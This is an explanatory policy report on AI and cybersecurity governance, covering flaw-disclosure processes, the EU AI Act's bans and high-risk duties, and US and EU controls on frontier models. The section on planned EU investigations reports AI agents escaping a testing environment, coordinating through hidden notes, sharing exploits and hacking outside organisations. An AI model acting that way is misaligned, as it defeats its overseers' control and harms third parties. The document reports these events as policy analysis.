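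It is unclear how much the cuts have weakened American security. The fall in patching that Verizon found in 2025 coincided with the cuts, but the growing number of flaws is an equally plausible cause. In August 2026 five Democratic members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study the effects, complaining that Congress did not know enough about the changes (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). In October CISA announced a yearlong review of its own services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

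### Agencies that both fix flaws and exploit them

A government that discovers a software flaw can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep it secret and use it to spy on an adversary. Intelligence agencies want to keep some flaws secret, while cybersecurity agencies usually want them fixed. In Britain, GCHQ employs both intelligence and cybersecurity staff.

The United States decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board of officials from several departments, including intelligence, defence, commerce and homeland security. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying against how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. If the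 members cannot agree, they vote. The NSA, which exploits flaws itself, runs the secretariat.

In 2018, GCHQ published its own process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, with disclosure as the starting point. A technical panel that includes NCSC experts considers each flaw. If anyone on the panel wants to keep it secret, a more senior board decides. The head of the NCSC, whose job is to defend Britain, has real influence as chair of the committee that oversees the process, but also works for GCHQ.

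Outsiders can check very little of this. A US intelligence report for the 2023 financial year said the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process but did not say how many it had kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it disclosed. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but that figure could include flaws it had already used for years.

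Two Windows flaws show the risk of keeping a flaw secret and the benefit of reporting it. The NSA reportedly used one for more than five years in a hacking tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and disrupted at least a third of England's NHS hospital trusts, not all of which had installed the patch. Two years later the NCSC found a similar flaw, BlueKeep, and reported it to Microsoft, which released a fix before any attack like WannaCry. Edwards later found that organisations fixed BlueKeep by CISA's deadline more than 60% of the time, compared with 40% for all flaws on CISA's list.

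France avoids some of this conflict by keeping ANSSI separate from its foreign intelligence service and the military's cyber command. Companies may find it easier to report flaws to an agency that does not carry out hacking operations. But separation leaves ANSSI more dependent on what the intelligence service chooses to share, and the prime minister or president must still settle disputes between the two.

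AI will make these decisions harder. Officials designed both processes for a modest number of flaws found by human experts, and a capable AI agent could find many more. They also wrote the rules before anyone worried about jailbreaks. An intelligence agency might want to keep a jailbreak secret so that it could manipulate an adversary's AI agent, even though criminals could use the same jailbreak on a British bank's agent.

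### Advice on securing AI

In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for developing secure AI systems. BSI and ANSSI were among the agencies from 18 countries that endorsed them. The guidelines cover a system from design to maintenance. They advise developers to consider likely attacks before choosing a model, protect the weights, and give users secure settings by default.

Smaller groups of agencies have since published guidance on narrower problems. In April 2024 they advised organisations on how to run AI systems built by others. They published guidance on protecting training data in May 2025, and on AI in industrial control systems, where a wrong answer could damage equipment or injure someone, in December 2025.

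On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) published the newest joint guide, on AI agents, with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

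A company that followed this advice would have to give up much of what businesses buy agents to do, such as handling customer accounts. The advice also mainly protects the organisation that uses the agent. It would not have helped Services Australia in June, when an agent belonging to OpenAI broke into its portal.

There is little evidence that organisations follow the guidance. In a British government survey published in 2024, 47% of businesses that used AI had no specific security practices for it, and another 13% did not know whether they had any. In more recent World Economic Forum surveys, the share of organisations that check the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. But respondents may count a quick look at a supplier's website as a check, and none of these surveys shows whether the agencies' advice caused anyone to act.

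The guidance may have more influence as a basis for formal standards. Britain turned the 2023 guidelines into a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code that spring. A hospital can require suppliers to meet the specification in its contracts and reject those that don't. CISA's new patching directive uses contracts in a similar way. It does not apply to contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

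### Which lessons carry over to AI

Deadlines should be easier to enforce on AI developers in one respect, because an AI security body would need to check only a handful of companies. Federal agencies had to fix more than 12 million instances of CISA's listed flaws in the first two years, since every vulnerable machine needed its own repair. A developer that improves the safeguards on a closed model can protect all its customers at once.

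But CISA can set repair deadlines because it lists only flaws that have a fix or workaround. Many jailbreaks have neither, so they would not qualify. A government could still set deadlines for things a developer can control, such as confirming a report, reproducing the attack and measuring how much harder the attack has become to carry out. The government would have to keep each listed jailbreak confidential for as long as it worked.

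Independent measurement will be harder for AI than for cybersecurity. Bitsight scanned a million organisations without needing anyone's permission, and CISA's dashboard shows neglected systems whether or not officials want to report them. An AI tester can check a public chatbot without the company's permission, but not its unreleased models. The nearest equivalent to CISA's dashboard would be automatic reporting to a regulator from the company's own records, which companies would probably resist because the records contain trade secrets and customers' data.

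Britain has already tried giving experts deep access to one company's technology. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearance could examine its source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre later oversaw its work. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment posed a manageable risk, and a year later it reported that Huawei had made no material progress in fixing the faults it had found. Ministers did not bar British operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment until 2020, after American sanctions had cast doubt on the company's supply of chips.

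The Huawei centre's engineers knew the equipment well and could describe its faults in public, but they could not make the company rewrite its software. AISI is in a similar position with the AI companies, although the companies may be more willing than Huawei to fix what it finds. The centre's reports gave ministers good reasons to act, but for two years ministers did not require operators to stop buying the equipment, partly because replacing it would be expensive. A government that runs its public services on one company's AI model could face the same problem.

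The NCSC's takedown service has no good equivalent for open-weight models. Removing a phishing site ends that attack and forces the criminal to pay for another site, but downloaded copies of a model stay in use after a website removes it. Agencies would have months before attackers catch up, and they would do more good by using that time to repair the software such a model could attack. CISA's list and deadlines would apply to those repairs unchanged.

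## How do laws decide which uses of AI to ban or restrict?

Most AI laws start from what people use a model for, while testing bodies examine what it can do. The same model can plan a holiday or choose which job applicants get an interview, and legislators worry much more about the second use. The EU's AI Act, the fullest law of this kind, bans ten practices and sets special duties for a longer list of high-risk uses. Most of those duties will not apply until December 2027 or later.

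### How the Act sorts risks

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Suppose one system injures one user in a million and another wrongly refuses benefits to one applicant in a hundred. To say which is riskier, someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one injury.

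Legislators made these comparisons themselves and listed the results in the Act, which contains no scale for making them. A company therefore classifies its system mainly by looking up the system's purpose in the lists.

The lists create three tiers of regulated use. The first is banned practices, and the second is high-risk uses, which are legal if the organisations involved meet certain duties. The third tier covers systems that could deceive people, as Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. For example, companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and mark synthetic images, audio, video and text. Other uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

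Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

### The ten banned practices

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Must seriously distort a decision and be likely to cause significant harm |
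| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Must seriously distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
| Making realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent | Does not cover cartoons or edits that reveal nothing more |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Defences in national law, for example for police work |
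| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Must lead to unfair treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
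| Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three purposes, with authorisation |

Most of these bans are narrower than they sound. The ban on manipulation, for example, applies only when the manipulation seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm, so an advertisement that persuades someone to buy an expensive phone is legal.

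The two new bans on sexual material took effect on 2 December 2026. They come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments added the bans to the Commission's proposal after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026.

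A provider breaks the new rules if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks them if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make the material without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include refusals, filters and acting on reports of abuse.

This makes the quality of a safeguard a legal question. A single successful jailbreak would not prove a violation, because the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. A provider that ignored reports of a jailbreak that worked every time would be in a much weaker position. For an open-weight model, regulators must consider how the developer released it, since the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

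### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be classed as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category by excluding software that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger could still be high-risk.

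The other route is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, including face and emotion recognition
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity
- education, including admissions and marking
- employment, including hiring, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, including benefits, credit scores and emergency calls
- law enforcement
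- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A provider can avoid high-risk status for a system on this list if the system poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. The European Commission's *Article 6* shows the text from before the amendments, but this exemption has not changed.

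The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their work performance, health or reliability. Many of the listed uses consist of judging individuals, and without this rule providers could claim the exemption by describing much of this judging as preparation for a human decision.

### What providers and deployers must do

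The provider of a high-risk system must look for risks throughout the system's life, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must check its training data for bias, keep technical documents, and design the system so that it records events and a person can oversee it. It must also test the system against targets set in advance.

For most uses in Annex III, the provider itself then checks that the system meets the rules and declares that it does. Only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. This process is much lighter than approving a new medicine, where a regulator reviews the evidence before anyone can buy it.

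Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and normally keep the system's records for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Public authorities, and companies that use AI for credit scores or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using one. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* adds that people can complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems.

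### Three systems, step by step

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* start with whether the product is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. One can then check the bans, the high-risk lists and the exemption.

Software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants is an AI system if it learned to do this from past hiring decisions, whereas a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by exam mark is not. No ban applies to ranking as such, but the software is high-risk because Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The exemption for tools that only prepare for a human decision does not apply, because the software profiles applicants by predicting how well they would do the job. A tool that only converted CVs to a standard format could qualify for the exemption.

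Suppose a call centre uses software that detects anger in its employees' voices. A voice can be biometric data, so this is emotion recognition, and using it on employees has been illegal since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives almost exactly this example. If the company used the software only on its customers, the ban would not apply, but the system would be high-risk under Annex III. If the software analysed typed messages, neither rule would apply, because text alone is not biometric data. A manager could therefore still monitor employees' moods through their emails, subject to data protection and employment law.

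Police may legally use live face recognition for only three purposes. They may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, which include murder and armed robbery but not shoplifting, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law.

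Police can use live face recognition for a permitted purpose only if their country has a law that allows it. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours. They may not take action that harms someone's legal position based on a match alone.

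In a hypothetical case, cameras scan 50,000 faces at a station and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000, so it raises about five false alarms. If it also finds the one wanted person there, five of the six people it flags are innocent.

The rules are looser when police search recorded footage later, which is high-risk but not banned, and police generally need permission within 48 hours. In March 2025 Hungary let police use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Attending such a march was a minor offence, so live identification would have violated the Act. But the ban would not apply if police compared photographs afterwards, and the permission rule for recorded footage does not start until December 2027. Countries can adopt stricter rules, but a government that wants to watch protesters is unlikely to do so.

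### Who enforces the rules

Each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities, which can investigate AI systems and order companies to correct or withdraw them. Spain created an AI supervision agency for this, Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, and Italy divided the work between its digital and cybersecurity agencies.

The 2026 amendments gave the EU AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also built the general-purpose model inside them, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the Office would supervise OpenAI if it sold its own recruitment software, but a Spanish authority would supervise a Spanish company that built similar software on OpenAI's model. A national authority can ask the Office to act on a case, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

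The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most other violations it is €15 million or 3%, and for misleading an authority it is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. For a banned practice, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million, and one with a turnover of €5 million could pay up to €350,000.

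| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |
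| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect do not have to meet the new requirements until someone significantly changes their design. A recruitment company that launches its software in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply to an identical product launched a month later. Frequent updates may limit this advantage, but companies still have a reason to launch early.

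### The military exclusion

These rules do not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could use face recognition to select targets, or an intelligence agency could use it to follow a politician, without meeting the Act's requirements. The Act would apply if the police used the same system for ordinary criminal investigations.

The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. As a result, software that screens CVs faces more duties under the Act than software that helps decide whom to kill. Yet the targeting software would rank very high by the Act's own definition of risk, since the harm is death and an error may be impossible to correct.

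Other rules fill part of the gap. The laws of war apply whatever technology an army uses, and a 2023 US Defense Department directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. But the department can change its own directive, and outsiders rarely get to examine these systems. AISI and CAISI study national security risks, but they focus mainly on how criminals and hostile states could misuse commercial models, not on their own governments' weapons.

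### South Korea, the United States and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also regulates AI according to how it is used. AI is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area, such as health care, energy, hiring or lending. For these systems, companies must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, provide human supervision and keep records. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry.

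The Korean law bans no uses. Ranking job applicants would count as high-impact, much as it counts as high-risk in Europe, but an employer would not break the Korean law just by using software to read workers' emotions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could afford that, so enforcement depends more on the ministry's power to order corrections and on companies' concern for their reputations than on fines.

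The US federal rules cover only the government's own use of AI. Under an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and give people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memo does not cover national security systems.

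Britain has no general list of banned or high-risk uses. In 2023 the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The privacy regulator handles personal data, for example, and the medicines regulator handles medical software.

This approach has stopped some uses. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In 2024 the privacy regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check staff attendance. Both decisions came after the systems had been in use for some time, and the first required someone to sue the police. British police still use live face recognition, and no specific statute sets out when they may do so.

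| Place | Who must comply | What triggers the duties | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers and deployers, public and private | A listed product or use | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| South Korea | Companies that develop or offer AI | Significant effects in a listed area | Up to 30 million won |
| US federal government | Federal agencies | A principal role in a significant decision | The agency must stop using the system |
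| UK | Anyone covered by existing laws | Existing rules on data, discrimination or products | Depends on the law |

### Do fixed lists go out of date?

A list can cover only the uses its drafters thought of. The original Act had no specific ban on apps that undress people in photographs, although such apps already existed when legislators were negotiating it. Companion chatbots may be another gap, because software that acts as a teenager's closest friend does not clearly belong to any of the eight areas in Annex III.

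The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the annex's eight areas. It must consider, among other things, how independently the system acts, whether people can avoid it and whether its harm is reversible. Parliament and the member states must agree to any new area or ban. South Korea's government can add areas by presidential decree, which should be faster but gives companies less warning.

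Defenders of the system can point to the new bans as evidence that it works. The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, legislators added the bans during negotiations, and the bans took effect about a year after the proposal, which is quick for the EU. But legislators already had a bill they could add the bans to, and a scandal had made them hard to oppose. Uses whose harms are less visible may take much longer to ban.

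Lists also give companies and the public some certainty about which uses are covered. Under the American test, an agency has to decide whether an AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision, and a manager can always claim to have relied on other factors too. An EU employer whose software ranks applicants can't avoid the rules this way, because the EU's list includes that use.

### Can companies classify themselves?

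A provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, and has a financial reason to decide that it does. Even honest companies can struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, examined 106 business systems against the draft Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

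Official guidance that should have reduced this uncertainty is late. The Act required guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft in July.

Letting companies decide whether a law covers them can make compliance hard to check. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but employers decide whether their tool plays a large enough role in hiring decisions to be covered. Researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the others did not use such tools, had decided that the law did not cover theirs, or had ignored it.

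The EU partly addresses that problem. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, show them to an authority on request and list the system in a public database. But the 2026 amendments removed the short summary of those reasons from the public entry. Journalists and campaigners can now see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why it thinks its system meets that condition. The change saves providers very little work, since they still have to write the full assessment, and it makes bad claims harder to spot.

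### What does compliance cost?

In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's price.

The study behind those figures also estimated that a company without a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A company with a single product would pay more for the system than the product was worth, while at the lower estimate a company with 20 products would pay less than €10,000 per product. The cost objection is therefore strongest for small companies and weak for large ones, many of which already have such procedures.

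The 2026 amendments respond by letting small and medium-sized companies use simpler documents and, if they are not part of a larger group, simpler quality procedures. The European Commission argued in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the changes would help businesses while keeping the Act's benefits for safety and fundamental rights. Nobody can yet check either the savings or the original estimates, because the high-risk duties have not started.

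### Late authorities and little enforcement

The EU has conceded part of the complaint about national authorities. In the recitals to the amendments, it said it was postponing the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards were late and so were the national authorities, which member states were supposed to have appointed by August 2025.

The delay disadvantages the people the duties are meant to protect. An applicant whom biased software rejects in 2027 can still use discrimination and data protection law, but may struggle to prove anything without the records and explanations that the Act would have required. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-led work on the amendments, defended them in the European Parliament's *AI Act* as providing legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

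The Commission had wanted the start of the duties to depend on when standards became available, but legislators chose new fixed dates that apply even if the standards are late again, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they may also expect a second postponement if the standards are not ready by late 2027, and so put off the work.

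Staffing is another weakness. The amendments gave the EU AI Office many more systems to supervise and included a promise of adequate resources, but no staffing or budget figures.

The first eight bans are the only real test of enforcement so far. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* recorded no formal enforcement action over them by about mid-2026. That is weak evidence, because the site is not an official register and some investigations may be confidential. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, which should eventually produce a better count. A lack of fines could also mean companies stopped the banned practices, but nobody has published evidence of that.

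Data protection authorities have done more, under the older General Data Protection Regulation. In 2022 Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse emotions in customer service calls. Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the EU, built a face database from photographs on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total, but Clearview disputed their jurisdiction. The AI Act now bans the same kind of scraping and allows higher fines, but regulators would still have trouble collecting them from a company with no European assets.

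## How can a government hold back a very capable model?

A government can attach duties to a model itself, whatever people use it for. The EU does this once the computing used to train a model reaches a certain amount. The United States invites developers to let officials test their best models before release, and in June 2026 its use of export law took two models off the market for 19 days. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. None of the three can retrieve a model's weights after the developer has published them.

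### The EU's computing threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their misuse or failure could do serious harm across the EU. Legislators could not measure that danger directly, so the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

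A developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token in the training data, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data needs 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. Training the smaller model on 16.7 trillion tokens would also exceed the threshold.

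The threshold is only a rough guide to danger, and the Act allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model is above it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, based on factors such as its abilities and how many people use it. It can change the threshold as technology improves.

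### Duties above the threshold

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and tampering. These duties apply even if the model is open-weight, although the Act excuses smaller open models from some paperwork.

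The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into a procedure. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework describing how they will judge risks. They must cover four risks in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer decides in advance what level it will accept. It then tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it is supposed to hold the model back until it has reduced that risk.

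So in Europe the developer makes the first decision about release, using limits it wrote itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but has to find another way to show that it does.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

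### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first use of these powers will probably involve models that escaped from tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

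OpenAI's researchers later traced their incident to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned security tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partly finished exploits and divided up the work.

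Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Formal requests matter because the Commission can fine a developer for false or incomplete answers. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

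On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. An investigation would not necessarily end in a fine.

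### Does the Act cover research?

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

The Act makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it may not help the Commission much. The phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, such as trying out medical software in a hospital. It does not easily cover an agent that gets out of a laboratory by accident.

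The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of developers of systemic-risk models. They must assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, and that word would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The duty concerns risks in the EU, which may be why the Commission asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based there.

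The exemption looks strongest for a model that the developer never releases, and weaker for one that later goes on sale in Europe, because the developer should have assessed that model before release. If the companies' argument succeeds, the Commission will have to wait until a model reaches the market, even though an unreleased model can already break into other people's computers. Changing this would probably require amending the Act.

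### The American order and the 19-day shutdown

The US review began with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens with criticism of "overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on classified tests.

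Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a very capable model before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The law firm notes that public release usually comes after partners get access, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. If a question went beyond what the safeguards allowed, a less capable model normally answered it instead (Paul, Weiss, 2026). On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took a much more forceful step. Citing national security, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model.

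The directive also applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

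The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It is debatable whether the department had the authority to impose the controls. Export law normally covers sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, but a customer who types questions into Fable 5 receives only answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

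On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

A White House official said the administration had finished the detailed rules for its review by the August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). On 4 August officials explained the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would show the details only to participants.

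Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said it defined neither term clearly. Companies are to submit models that are almost ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of who uses them and limits on access by the company's own staff.

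That last condition could matter more than the 30 days. A company that cannot use its new model internally cannot use it to develop the next one, and most proposals for regulating AI do not cover internal use. But a review that begins just before launch comes too late for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while the model was still in testing.

There is a case for some secrecy, because a published hacking test could end up in a model's training data, and a detailed account of what a model can attack would interest criminals. But a Semafor columnist argued that the government was hiding very little, because methods for judging these models were still immature. If so, publishing the framework would have done little harm, and outside researchers could have helped improve it.

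De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, shows that a government can publish what triggers a review and still keep the tests secret. For decades, American export rules for encryption listed the key length that brought a product under control, so companies could work out their obligations, while officials' methods of assessing products stayed classified. Rules for AI might similarly name the kinds of automated hacking that trigger a review.

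De Mooy also writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. Any such instruction did not cover all assessments, because CAISI published results on two Chinese models in July.

### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

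Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that demanded incident reports from AI companies in October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Stan reports that it will commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and keeping control of models.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

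| What each of the six companies promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

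A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company also hires its own auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but in the United States the auditors of listed companies answer to a regulator that Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. AI auditors have no such regulator and no agreed set of rules to check companies against.

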